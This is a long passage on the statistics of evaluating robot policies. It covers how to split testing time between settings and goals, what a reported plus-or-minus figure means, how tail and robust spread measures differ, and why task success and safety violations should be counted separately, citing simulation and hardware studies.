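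The 95% interval widens even more. With only five averages, the estimate of their spread is itself poor, so the interval has to extend 2.78 standard errors to each side instead of the usual 1.96. That puts the lower end at about 20%, while the calculation for independent runs puts it at 54%. (Such intervals are crude for averages this close to 100%, but the difference in width is real.)

### How far to trust an estimate of *r*

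Five conditions give only a rough estimate of *r*. If one condition produced all three successes, leaving out the condition that always failed reduces *r* from 0.75 to 0.25. A standard 95% interval for *r* runs from about 0.4 to 0.97 for that split and from about 0.2 to 0.93 for the other, but it is only a guide here because it assumes bell-shaped scores.

*r* also depends on the policy. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two other imitation-trained policies on putting an energy bar on a tray, running each policy twice from the same ten starting conditions. One policy succeeded in 13 of its 20 runs. It failed both runs from two conditions and one of the two runs from three others, which gives an *r* of 0.39, so its 20 runs are worth about 14 independent ones. The other policy succeeded in 14 runs, but its two runs from each condition always ended the same way. Its estimated *r* is 1, so the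 repeats added nothing and its 20 runs are worth 10.

The hardware results in *Phys2Real* allow a similar estimate for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy succeeded in 19 of 24 runs with the weight in one position and 5 of 21 with it in the other, which gives an *r* of about 0.45. But the two positions were the ends of the range, so they probably exaggerate the variation between typical settings.

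Estimating *r* requires at least two episodes in some settings. One data set that Anwar and colleagues reused contained a single run of each policy on each of 81 tasks, so they could not tell how much a repeat would have differed and had to assume a fixed spread. A team that runs one goal per setting can still calculate the standard error of its average from the spread of the scores, but it can't tell whether a failure was due to the setting or to the goal.

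### Choosing the number of goals

Let *K* be the time it takes to prepare a setting, *k* the time for one episode, and *T* the total time for the test. Each setting takes *K* + *gk*, so the team can afford *m* = *T*/(*K* + *gk*) settings. Putting this into the formula for the variance gives

(*B* + *W*/*g*)(*K* + *gk*)/*T* = (*BK* + *Wk* + *Bkg* + *WK*/*g*)/*T*.

Only *Bkg* and *WK*/*g* depend on the number of goals. As *g* rises, *Bkg* grows, because the extra goals use up time for new settings, and *WK*/*g* shrinks. Their product doesn't depend on *g*, and two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting them equal gives the best number of goals per setting:

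*g* = √((*K*/*k*) × (1 − *r*)/*r*).

The best number of goals per setting does not depend on the total time *T*, so a team that gets an extra day should use it to test more settings, with the same number of goals in each.

Suppose a team has 240 minutes, a setting takes 20 minutes to prepare, an episode takes 2 minutes, and *r* is 0.2. The formula gives √(10 × 4), or about 6.3 goals per setting. The table compares this with other ways to divide the time. The standard error is in units of the total standard deviation, √(*B* + *W*).

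| Settings × goals | Episodes | Minutes | Effective number | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 50 | 100 | 240 | 9.3 | 0.33 |
| 4 × 20 | 80 | 240 | 16.7 | 0.24 |
| 6 × 10 | 60 | 240 | 21.4 | 0.22 |
| 7 × 6 | 42 | 224 | 21.0 | 0.22 |
| 8 × 5 | 40 | 240 | 22.2 | 0.21 |
| 10 × 2 | 20 | 240 | 16.7 | 0.24 |

Testing in seven settings with 6 goals each gives a more precise estimate of the success rate than testing in two settings with 50 goals each, although it provides fewer than half as many episodes. For a policy that succeeds 80% of the time, the total standard deviation is 40 percentage points, so the standard error is about 9 points with seven settings and 13 with two. Eight settings with 5 goals each do slightly better than seven because they use the whole 240 minutes.

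Using only two settings is even worse in practice, because the team has to estimate the spread between settings from the test itself. With seven setting averages, a 95% interval extends 2.45 standard errors each way, or about 21 points in this example. With two, it extends 12.7 standard errors each way, which is more than the whole range from 0 to 100%. *HolidayFactory 1.0* warns that cluster-robust estimates, which correct for dependence within groups of results, can also be unreliable when there are few groups.

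The team won't know *r* before the test, but a rough guess is usually good enough because the standard error changes little around the best design. In the table, it changes little for anything from five to ten goals. Two settings with 50 goals each would give a smaller standard error than eight settings with 5 goals each only if *r* were below about 0.04. For an *r* of 0.75, the highest estimate for the shirts, the formula gives fewer than two goals per setting even when a new setting takes ten times the resources of an episode.

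The formula also assumes that one kind of change is slow and the other quick. When several things vary, the team can choose which to hold fixed in blocks, and it is best off if the slow changes also affect the results least. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* describes 2,331 hardware runs of an imitation-trained policy on three tasks, covering three table heights, three camera positions and every reachable object position on a grid. Object position affected the results most, then camera position, then table height. This order is convenient because a tester could keep the table at one height for several runs and move the object between them.

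That ranking depends on how large the changes were. The unfamiliar object positions were about six inches from the training positions, the unfamiliar camera position was about two and a half feet away, and the unfamiliar table height differed by only one inch. The policy also did much worse at the lowest table height than at the highest, although it had trained on the same number of demonstrations at both. A team that tested at only one height because height ranked as least important could have got a misleading average.

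### Letting earlier results choose the next run

These designs all fix the settings in advance, but a team can also choose each run based on the results so far. The same paper tests this with a statistical model that predicts the score for every combination of height, camera and object position. The model starts from 30 random runs. The tester then runs a combination that should be especially informative, such as one where the prediction is least certain, and updates the model. In a replay of the recorded results, the adaptive method typically predicted the scores as accurately after 60 to 80 runs as random selection did after 100. The team has to average the model's predictions for all combinations, because a plain average of the chosen runs would give too much weight to combinations where the model was uncertain.

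Counting runs, however, leaves out the time spent changing settings. A method that requires a new camera position after every run could save 30 runs and still take longer. To account for this, Anwar and colleagues score each candidate by how much information the experiment should add to the model, divided by one plus a multiple of the time needed to switch to it. The tester therefore moves to a new scene only when the expected gain justifies the switch. They also run each chosen experiment three times before choosing again, because this was often more efficient in preliminary trials.

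These results also came from replaying old data, some from hardware and some from simulation. In many cases, the method estimated each policy's average performance on each task with less effort than random selection, but it was only marginally better at predicting the full spread of outcomes. A test of one policy in seven settings would give the model very little data to learn from. A fixed plan is simpler and needs no such model.

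### New goals in each setting, or the same ones

So far each setting has had its own new goals. Many teams instead mark six target positions on the table and use them in every setting. This makes the settings easier to compare. If the policy does worse with a heavy load, the reason can't be that the heavy load happened to get harder targets.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the same reason for matching starting conditions when comparing policies. In the shirt-folding test, the two policies had overall success rates of 72% and 80%. A team that ran one policy mostly from two easy conditions and the other mostly from the two difficult ones could have concluded that one was far better.

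But repeating the goals makes them a small sample too. To see the effect, divide the within-setting variance *W* into *A*, the variation in how hard the goals are, and *E*, the chance that remains when the policy attempts the same goal again. The variance of the overall mean is then

- *B*/*m* + *A*/(*mg*) + *E*/(*mg*) with new goals in each setting
- *B*/*m* + *A*/*g* + *E*/(*mg*) with the same *g* goals in every setting.

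If the team repeats the same six goals in all seven settings, it tries only 6 different goals instead of 42. If *A* and *E* each make up half of *W*, the standard error in the earlier example rises from 0.22 to 0.32, almost as high as with two settings. But the noise in the difference between two setting averages falls by about 30%.

The split assumes that a hard goal is about equally hard in every setting. The tests with table heights and camera positions give some support to this, because when two conditions were unfamiliar at once, the score fell by roughly the sum of the separate drops. If some goals were hard only with a heavy load, the comparison between loads would be noisier, even with repeated goals.

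Object position had the largest effect in those tests, and repeated runs of an identical configuration showed consistent behaviour, so *A* was large and *E* was small. For such a policy, reusing the same few positions in every setting is a poor way to estimate the average but a very good way to compare table heights.

A team can get some of both benefits by repeating the kinds of goal but not the exact goals. Snyder and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement for comparing policies. If there are two types of starting condition and the tester draws one at random for each of 100 trials, one type may come up 55 times and the other 45. Drawing from a prepared list without replacement ensures that every policy is tested on every type equally often. Similarly, the tester could divide the table into six zones and draw a new target from each zone in each setting. Every setting then gets the same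 mix of near and far targets, and the test still covers 42 different targets.

### Ten executions of the same trajectory

Some tests repeat the whole trajectory, not only the goal. Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-DP*, trained policies by imitation and tested them on a real Franka arm in four tasks. For each task, the policy generated five trajectories, each from a different arrangement of the objects, and the arm executed each trajectory ten times. All 200 executions succeeded.

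The arm carried out each trajectory without feedback or replanning, so the policy made no new decisions during the ten executions. The repeats test whether the arm follows the same commands accurately enough and whether small differences in contact spoil the result. This matters because a trajectory that works only seven times in ten is no use in a factory. But each task has only five trajectories to show how the policy performs when the objects are in different positions.

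In simulation, the same method succeeded in 74% to 86% of episodes with random starting states on the hardest task, hanging up a tool, depending on the training setup. A policy with an 86% success rate has a 47% chance of producing five good trajectories in a row, but only about one chance in 2,000 of succeeding from all of fifty independent starting states. So a policy that fails from one arrangement in seven could plausibly have produced the perfect hardware record. Yeganegi and colleagues say that they did not intend the experiment as a comprehensive benchmark.

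We can't tell from these results how many independent runs the fifty count as, because no run failed and so there is no variance to divide into *B* and *W*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate for each task is 5.8% if they count as fifty and 45% if they count as five.

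## Reporting spread as well as the mean

Most robot papers summarise a test as a mean plus or minus a second number. That number can be the standard deviation of the scores over episodes, over setting averages or over training seeds. It can also be the standard error of the mean, or half the width of a 95% confidence interval. These can differ by a factor of five for the same data, and papers don't always specify which one they report.

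### What the plus-or-minus sign means

In one hardware test, Peng and colleagues ran a pushing policy trained in simulation with the puck's friction held fixed. They report a success rate of 0.48 ± 0.10 over 27 trials but don't define the ±. A rate of 0.48 must mean 13 successes out of 27, and from that count a reader can calculate the measures of spread that the ± might stand for.

| Possible meaning | Value for 13 successes in 27 | With four times as many episodes |
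|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation over episodes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard error of the mean | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Half of a 95% confidence interval | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The figure matches the standard error, √(0.48 × 0.52/27), and the same formula reproduces the other entries in their results tables to within rounding. A reader who took it for a 95% interval would put the true success rate between 38% and 58%, but the actual 95% interval is roughly 29% to 67%. Peng and colleagues don't say how many episodes they ran with the packet of chips under the puck, but by the same formula, their result of 0.91 ± 0.04 implies roughly 40 to 70.

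Other papers use the ± sign differently. In *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), which tests robot policies in simulation, it means half of a 95% interval, calculated as 1.96 times the standard deviation of the success rate across 10,000 random resamples of the recorded episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use it for the standard deviation across training seeds, usually three. They divide by the number of seeds instead of one less than that number, which makes the figure 18% smaller than the usual estimate when there are three seeds. According to Abuelsamen, AutoEval describes ±10% as the natural variance of robot evaluations and doesn't explain how it calculated the intervals in its plots.

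*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) notes that a paper may report both a standard deviation and a confidence interval because they measure different things. The standard deviation describes how much results vary, and more data will not shrink it. The confidence interval describes how well the team knows the mean. When episodes are scored only as success or failure, the standard deviation over episodes adds nothing to the success rate *p*, because it is always √(*p*(1 − *p*)). It is informative only for finer scores such as the return.

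### The breakfast robot

*Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) argues that evaluations should report how much a fixed policy's return varies between episodes. Its example is a robot that cooks breakfast. Policy A makes an excellent breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, or about one day a week. Policy B makes a slightly less good breakfast every day. Both have the same average return, but most people would probably prefer B.

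Their measure of spread is the *median absolute deviation*. To calculate it, take the median return, find how far each episode's return lies from it, and take the median of those distances. They then combine the mean and the spread into one score:

score = mean return − α × spread.

The user chooses α, the weight on spread in the mean-minus-spread score, according to how much consistency matters, and α = 0 gives the ordinary mean. Flageat and colleagues call this score a "lower confidence bound", a name they take from Bayesian optimisation, but it is not a confidence limit on the mean. A confidence interval, as *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* defines it, contains the policy's true mean with high probability and narrows as the team runs more episodes. With more episodes, the mean-minus-spread score settles at a fixed value below the mean.

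The lower confidence bound on a success rate can be very different from the mean minus one standard deviation. For 38 successes in 50 trials, Gao and colleagues give a 95% lower confidence bound of about 64%, while the mean minus one standard deviation is 33%. With 5,000 trials and the same success rate of 76%, the confidence bound would rise to 75%, but the other figure would still be 33%.

Flageat and colleagues tested their measures on two simulated walking robots, a four-legged "Ant" and a two-legged "HalfCheetah". They trained policies with four algorithms, using ten seeds for each, and ran every policy for 256 episodes under several kinds of noise. Two of the algorithms, SAC and TD3, are widely used in reinforcement learning. The third, ES (evolution strategies), tries random changes to the policy's weights and moves towards those that earn more reward. The fourth, R-ES, is a variant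 of ES that also favours a low spread. The table shows the results for the Ant with random starting states. Its standard deviations are approximate, calculated from the scores Flageat and colleagues give for α = 2.

| Algorithm | Mean return | Median absolute deviation | Score, α = 2,000 | Standard deviation | Score, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7,269 | 1.70 | 3,646 | 770 | 5,722 |
| ES | 5,306 | 0.31 | 4,627 | 50 | 5,202 |
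| R-ES | 5,156 | 0.11 | 4,865 | 20 | 5,115 |
| TD3 | 4,796 | 0.74 | 2,394 | 800 | 3,199 |

(The scores don't follow exactly from the other columns, because each published figure is a separate average over seeds.)

SAC has the highest mean. It also scores higher than R-ES when the score uses the standard deviation, but R-ES scores higher when it uses the median absolute deviation. The ranking also depends on α, with SAC falling behind R-ES once α exceeds about 1,270 for the median absolute deviation or about 2.8 for the standard deviation. Flageat and colleagues suggest putting the mean and the spread on the same scale first, so that α is interpretable. A team should also fix α before it sees the results, because otherwise it could choose a value that makes its preferred algorithm win.

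Evolution strategies didn't always reduce the spread. On HalfCheetah, plain ES had a larger median absolute deviation than TD3 under four of the five kinds of noise.

### What robust estimators leave out

With the median absolute deviation as its measure of spread, the score can't distinguish the two policies in the breakfast example that motivated it. Suppose a perfect breakfast scores 1 and a burned one scores 0, so policy A averages 0.85, and suppose policy B always scores 0.85. Policy A's median is 1, and 85% of its breakfasts score exactly that, so its median absolute deviation is 0, the same as policy B's. Both policies therefore get a score of 0.85 for every value of α.

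Flageat and colleagues also suggest the *interquartile range*, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which they consider a better indication of the worst returns. For policy A both percentiles are 1, so this range is also 0. The standard deviation is 0.36 for policy A and 0 for policy B. With α = 1, policy A scores 0.49 and policy B scores 0.85.

These estimators are attractive because they resist outliers, but this also makes them miss rare failures. The median absolute deviation is 0 whenever more than half of the episodes have the same score, and the interquartile range is unaffected by anything that happens in fewer than a quarter of them. The scores of real breakfasts would vary a little, but the two measures would then mostly describe variation among the good ones.

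Something similar seems to have happened in the simulated results. SAC's median absolute deviation on the Ant was 1.70, which would imply a standard deviation of about 2.5 if the returns were normally distributed, but the actual standard deviation was about 300 times that. The median return, 7,437, was also higher than the mean. A policy that earned 7,437 in most episodes, but only about 3,700 in one out of 22, would have this mean and standard deviation. The published averages don't show individual episodes, so the real pattern may be different, but some returns must have been much worse than the median.

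Flageat and colleagues have good reason to prefer robust estimators, because evaluations often use few episodes and a single outlier can then dominate the standard deviation. Suppose 19 pushing episodes have returns near −60 with a standard deviation of 5, but in the twentieth the tracking system loses the puck and the recorded return is −200. The standard deviation rises to about 32, while the median absolute deviation stays near 3. The standard deviation is also unstable when bad events are real but rare. Over five mornings with policy A, there is a 44% chance that no breakfast burns, which makes the standard deviation 0. Otherwise it is at least 0.45.

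A formula for removing outliers can't distinguish a tracking error from a puck that really fell off the table. With fifty hardware episodes, someone can watch the video of every outlier, exclude the measurement errors with a stated reason, and keep the rest.

The same caution applies to the interquartile mean, one of the outlier-resistant scores that Agarwal and Castro recommend for comparing algorithms. It discards the lowest and highest 25% of scores and averages the rest. Over 100 breakfasts from policy A, all 15 burned ones would be discarded and the result would be a perfect score. They also suggest the performance profile, which suits a deployment test better because it includes every run, plotting the share that score above each threshold.

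### Measuring the bad end directly

A team that worries about bad episodes can report them separately from the general spread. One option is a *low quantile*, such as the 10th percentile, the score that the worst tenth of episodes fall at or below. Another is the *mean of the worst tenth*, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which also reflects how bad those episodes are. The table compares these measures for the breakfast robot, using a version of policy A that burns fewer breakfasts.

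| Measure | Burns 15%, otherwise 1 | Burns 5%, otherwise 1 | Always 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Median absolute deviation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 10th percentile | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 0 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

The 10th percentile doesn't reflect failures that occur in fewer than a tenth of episodes. The mean of the worst tenth does. If a robot burns breakfast in 5% of episodes, for example, those failures make up half of the worst tenth and lower its mean.

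A spread measure can also count only deviations in the bad direction, as the *semideviation* does. In *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026), a case study of underwater robot navigation, this helped show that one of three policies was cautious but no safer than the other two. Its average was much worse than theirs, and in two of three scenarios it also had the largest semideviation.

An evaluator can estimate the mean of the worst tenth by sorting the episodes from worst to best and averaging the first tenth, which is five episodes out of fifty. When a tenth of the episodes isn't a whole number, *RCSP* (2026), which describes a planner for mobile robots, rounds it up. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, instead take exactly a tenth of the probability. In their example, a policy scores 0 in 4% of runs, 0.5 in 8% and 1 in the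 rest. The worst tenth is then the 4% that score 0 plus 6% that score 0.5, so its average is 0.3.

The mean score of the worst tenth of episodes can be redundant. If a policy falls short of the maximum score in less than a tenth of episodes, this measure depends only on the overall mean. When success scores 1 and failure scores 0, it equals 1 − 10*f*, where *f* is the failure rate, so a policy that fails 4% of the time gets 0.6. A policy that fails more than a tenth of the time gets 0. The measure is only worth reporting for a finer score, such as the return or the final distance between a puck and its target.

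Tetteh and Fleming show that an acceptable mean can hide episodes with very high safety costs. They tested simulated robots with a cost that grows with each violation and a budget of 25 per episode. On one pushing task, policies trained with their method had an average cost of 20, within the budget, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. The worst ten episodes out of 100 add a tenth of 204, or 20.4, to the mean, so they must account for practically all of the cost.

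The disadvantage is that the estimate uses few episodes. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that each of their figures uses only ten, and their figure of 204 has a standard deviation of 139 across three seeds. In a hardware test with fifty episodes, only five would count toward the estimate. Bourigault and colleagues get more precision in a simulator that can restart from any state by sampling mainly the steps that affect the worst outcomes. On a small grid-world task, this reduced the mean squared error by 76% compared with running complete episodes for the same number of simulated steps. The method can't be used on a physical robot, which has to run whole episodes.

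"The worst tenth" can also refer to settings or tasks. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) averages over the hardest tenth of tasks and writes this as CVaR with a subscript of 0.9, while Tetteh and Fleming use a subscript of 0.1 for the worst tenth of episodes. With seven settings, a tenth is less than one setting, so the team could just report the worst setting by name. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises reporting tail measures whenever the real system fails in the tail.

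### Differences between settings that are only chance

A setting may score worst by chance rather than because it is harder. If a policy's true success rate is 80% in every setting and the team runs ten episodes in each, the measured rates will have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/10) = 0.13. With five settings, the best and worst will typically differ by about 30 percentage points. With seven settings, six goals in each, and the same true rate of 80%, there is a 52% chance that at least one setting will score 50% or lower.

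Yang and colleagues make the same point about their simulated benchmark, where each policy gets ten episodes per task. The 95% interval for one task is about ±30 points when the success rate is near 50%, and ±19 points when it is near 90%. They recommend at least 100 episodes per task to draw conclusions about individual tasks, which few teams could run on physical robots.

A team can subtract *W*/*g* from the variance of the averages to remove this noise from the estimated spread, as in the shirt-folding estimate, though it can't remove the noise from a single setting's average. Suppose the averages have a standard deviation of 0.15, or a variance of 0.0225. With *W* = 0.16 and ten episodes per setting, chance accounts for 0.016 of that variance. The remaining 0.0065 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.08, about half the original 0.15.

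The result can be negative, and it will be more than half the time when all settings are equally hard. Researchers usually report a negative value as zero. A zero means only that the differences between settings were no larger than chance would produce, so a real difference could still exist.

Running more episodes per setting reduces noise, most of all where results vary widely. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by a language model, measured how much scores on 42 tasks varied over eight rounds. It then designed a test with extra episodes for the 23 most variable tasks and one episode for each of the others. The overall score varied less on this test, which takes 111 episodes, than when every task ran three times, which takes 126.

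### How little a few settings reveal about spread

A handful of settings gives a poor estimate of the spread, even with so many episodes per setting that chance no longer matters. If the true setting averages follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and *s* is the standard deviation of the *m* averages in the test, then (*m* − 1)*s*²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of that distribution give a 95% interval for σ², and the teaching text *Interval estimation for the variance* explains that taking square roots gives the interval for σ. The programming library Boost includes example code for this calculation.

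| Settings | Lower end, as a multiple of *s* | Upper end, as a multiple of *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.46 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 1.25 |

If the average success rates from five settings have a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation across settings is about 0.06 to 0.29. With three settings, the upper limit rises to 0.63, although the standard deviation of success rates can't exceed 0.5. These intervals assume a normal distribution, which success rates don't follow, especially near 100%, so they are only a guide.

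Comparing the spread of two policies is even harder. If each policy runs in its own five settings, the larger standard deviation must be at least 3.1 times the smaller for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Standard deviations of 0.05 for one policy and 0.10 for another, each over five settings, are therefore not enough to show that either policy is more consistent.

### Success rates near the limits

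An average success rate close to 100% limits the standard deviation between settings. If the average over all settings is μ, this standard deviation can't exceed √(μ(1 − μ)), which is 0.40 for an average of 80% and 0.14 for an average of 98%. A policy that averages 98% reaches the limit if it always succeeds in 98% of settings and always fails in the other 2%. A standard deviation of 0.14 can therefore mean complete failure in some settings for a policy that averages 98%, though it would be unremarkable for one that averages 80%.

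Sampling noise shrinks as the success rate approaches 100%, so a better policy can look more consistent across settings even when neither policy's true success rate varies between them. In that case, with ten episodes per setting, the per-setting averages have a standard deviation of 0.07 for a policy with a 95% success rate and 0.14 for one with a 70% success rate.

When every trial succeeds or every trial fails, the observed spread is zero. For ten successes out of ten, the redrawing method in *Beyond Reconstruction* would give ±0, because every redraw of ten identical results is the same, whereas the Wilson interval in *LLMs as MDP Designers* extends down to 72%. Peng and colleagues report 0.0 ± 0.0 over ten trials for a policy trained with one fixed set of physics, which had no spread in its results because it failed every time.

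A finer score also helps here, because a setting where the policy barely succeeds within the time limit will show up in the return.

### A model results table

Gao and colleagues list details that robot studies often report inadequately: the number of trials, the initial conditions, the success criteria, the uncertainty and how the policy failed. Abuelsamen notes that even RoboArena, a benchmark with thousands of hardware runs at seven institutions, gives neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials for each policy.

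The tables below use invented results to show how a report might present fifty runs of a pushing policy. The team drew five combinations of puck and surface at random from those the arm will handle in deployment, and tested the policy on ten new goals in each. A run again counts as a success if the puck ends within 7 cm of the target.

| Setting | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 150 g puck, bare table | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
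| 200 g puck, bare table | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 250 g puck, plastic sheet | 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 300 g puck, bare table | 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 400 g puck, plastic sheet | 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% |

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Policy tested | one set of weights, fixed before the test |
| Overall success rate | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| 95% interval, from the five setting averages | 58% to 98% |
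| Standard deviation of the setting averages | 0.16 |
| Standard deviation expected from chance alone | 0.13 |
| Between-setting standard deviation, corrected for chance | 0.10 (95% interval: 0 to about 0.4) |
| Final distance from the target, median | 3 cm |
| Final distance, 90th percentile | 14 cm |
| Final distance, mean of the worst five episodes | 24 cm |
| Types of failure | 6 pushed past the target, 5 lost contact with the puck |

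A paper might summarize these results as a success rate of 0.78 ± 0.06, where 0.06 is the standard error for fifty independent episodes. Readers would then not see how the policy did with the heavy puck, or that some failures ended far from the target.

The interval for the between-setting standard deviation covers almost every possible value. It runs from zero, which would mean the settings are all equally hard, to about the largest value possible for an average success rate of 78%.

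The result for the 400 g puck is ambiguous for the same reason. If the true success rate were 78% in all five settings, at least one setting would still score 5 out of 10 or lower in about one test in five. Ten new episodes with that puck would help resolve the ambiguity, because a single setting with a true success rate of 78% would score that low only about one time in twenty.

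## Task success and harm as separate measurements

The results table for the pushing policy has no row for harm. If the arm had hit a camera stand in three of the 39 successful runs, every figure in the table would be the same, because success depends only on where the puck ends up.

Many definitions of success leave out harm done during the run. When Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a physical robot on putting an energy bar on a tray, they counted a run as successful if the bar ended on the tray and the tray was on the table. Collisions with other items did not count as failures.

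The return doesn't measure safety either, even when the reward includes a penalty for harm. Suppose the reward in the pushing task subtracts 1 point for every step the puck is off the target and 50 points for hitting something. A run that hits something and reaches the target after 60 steps has a return of −110, the same as a run that hits nothing and takes 110 steps. A penalty of 250 would make a collision obvious in the return of a single run, since no run lasts more than 200 steps. But one collision in fifty runs would lower the average return by only 5 points, the same as taking five extra steps in every run.

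A robot that never moves breaks no safety limits, so a violation count alone doesn't measure whether a policy can do its task. The team has to record both task success and violations for every run.

### Four outcomes

A run can succeed or fail, and in either case it can break a safety limit or not. This gives four possible outcomes.

| | No violation | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Success** | The arm delivers the cup and disturbs nothing else | The arm delivers the cup but knocks over a bottle on the way |
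| **Failure** | The arm misses the cup, gives up or never moves | The arm drops the cup |

Any single percentage merges some of these outcomes. The success rate adds the two in the top row, so it includes the run with the bottle. The violation rate doesn't distinguish a robot that never moves from one that does the job carefully. Some benchmarks use the *safe success rate*, the share of runs that succeed without a violation. This is the best single figure for a robot's useful work, but it merges the other three outcomes. Two policies could both have a safe success rate of 60% even if one misses the cup in the remaining runs and the other breaks it.

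Separate success and violation rates don't show how many runs succeeded without a violation. If 40 of 50 runs succeed and 10 have violations, the number of safe successes could be from 30 to 40, depending on how many of the violations happened in successful runs. Reporting four counts, for successes and failures with and without violations, takes little more space and lets readers calculate all the rates.

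### Successful runs that break limits

Most of the recent evidence comes from simulation. Most of it also comes from large general-purpose policies that follow written instructions and were trained on recorded data, such as human demonstrations, rather than by reinforcement learning.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, built 97 simulated tasks that each have a safe solution and a more direct, unsafe one. In one task, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle rests on the can. If the robot simply picks up the can, the bottle falls, but the can still reaches the plate and the run counts as a success. The researchers ran four policies 30 times on each task. With ordinary instructions, the runs divided as follows (failed runs are calculated by subtraction).

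| | No violation | Violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Success** | 9.8% | 23.9% | 33.7% |
| **Failure** | 20.5% | 45.8% | 66.3% |

Of the successful runs, 70.8% broke the safety requirement for their task. Luo and colleagues designed every task to contain a hazard, so this figure does not estimate how often robots do harm in ordinary work. But they checked only one safety requirement per task, so they would not have counted other kinds of harm. In 240 videos, human reviewers confirmed about 96% of the violations that the automatic checks flagged, and the checks missed about 1% of the violations that the reviewers saw.

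When the instructions described the hazard, for example by telling the robot to relocate the bottle first, unsafe successes fell from 23.9% to 16.1% of all runs. Safe successes also fell, from 9.8% to 5.9%, so the robots succeeded less often overall. Of the runs that succeeded, 73% were unsafe, up from 71%.

In *SAFEMANIP*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) checked policies against safety rules on existing simulated tasks that were not designed around hazards. The rules include keeping a stable grasp until release and not reaching into a drawer before it is fully open. On 50 kitchen tasks drawn from the RoboCasa365 benchmark, each policy broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of its runs. On LIBERO, which has simpler tabletop tasks, the range was 3% to 27%. Each policy had 50 runs per task.

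A robot has more chances to break a rule during a longer task. On RoboCasa365, the share of runs with a violation rose from 12% for the simplest tasks to 60% for the longest. Huang and colleagues therefore also divide the number of violations by the number of occasions when a rule applied, such as each time the robot grasped something. Failed runs had between 1.7 and 7 times as many violations per occasion as successful ones, although every policy also broke rules in some successful runs.

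Another comparison covered three versions of one policy, each trained on different data. Their success rates ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%, but all three committed about 0.05 violations per occasion when a rule applied. Choosing the version with the highest success rate would have produced a much more capable robot, but not one less likely to break a rule on each such occasion.

### Robots that do nothing

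*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on 200 simulated household tasks. Three policies with no training on these tasks broke no limit in 78% to 83% of runs but succeeded in less than 2%. In at least half of the apparently safe runs, the robot never touched any object relevant to the task.

To take this into account, they split the violation rate into two factors:

violation rate = share of runs in which the robot touches a relevant object × violation rate among those runs.

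The split matters when a policy improves. Before training on the tasks, a policy called π0 touched a relevant object in 56.3% of runs and broke a limit in 29.6% of those, for an overall violation rate of 16.7%. After training on demonstrations, it touched a relevant object in 95.8% of runs and broke a limit in 24.8% of those, for an overall rate of 23.8%. It was less likely to break a limit once it touched an object, but it touched one so much more often that violations increased. An engineer trying to improve the policy would look at the violation rate among runs where it touched an object. Somebody deciding whether to install the robot also needs the overall rate, which is how often it will break a limit in use.

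The same effect can make a weak policy look safe. In *SafeStage*, the policy that least often left objects in an unsafe final position also had the lowest success rate, about 11%. Luo and colleagues suggest it may rarely have got as far as putting anything down.

### Thirty runs at a time on a real arm

Peng, Wang and colleagues also tested three of their trained policies on a physical Franka arm. In the tableware task, the arm had to retrieve an object from among other tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In the drawer task, it had to open a drawer and keep its path clear. Each policy ran each task 30 times in one fixed arrangement, then 30 more times under changed conditions, 15 with the target object's appearance changed and 15 with the objects moved. An operator scored every run.

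| Task and policy | Conditions | Success, no violation | Success, violation | Failure, no violation | Failure, violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tableware, π0.5 | normal | 26 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| | changed | 13 | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Tableware, π0 | normal | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| | changed | 8 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Tableware, GR00T N1.6 | normal | 2 | 2 | 24 | 2 |
| | changed | 0 | 4 | 14 | 12 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | normal | 16 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
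| | changed | 5 | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| Drawer, π0 | normal | 8 | 0 | 18 | 4 |
| | changed | 2 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.6 | normal | 1 | 0 | 8 | 21 |
| | changed | 1 | 2 | 25 | 2 |

The clearest case is in the first two rows, where the change in conditions took successes from 26 to 27 and violations from 0 to 17. A team that recorded only successes would have concluded that the change made no difference.

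None of the 30 normal runs had a violation, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 9.5% on the violation rate. That bound applies only to one arrangement of one scene. In the changed conditions, the observed violation rate was 57%.

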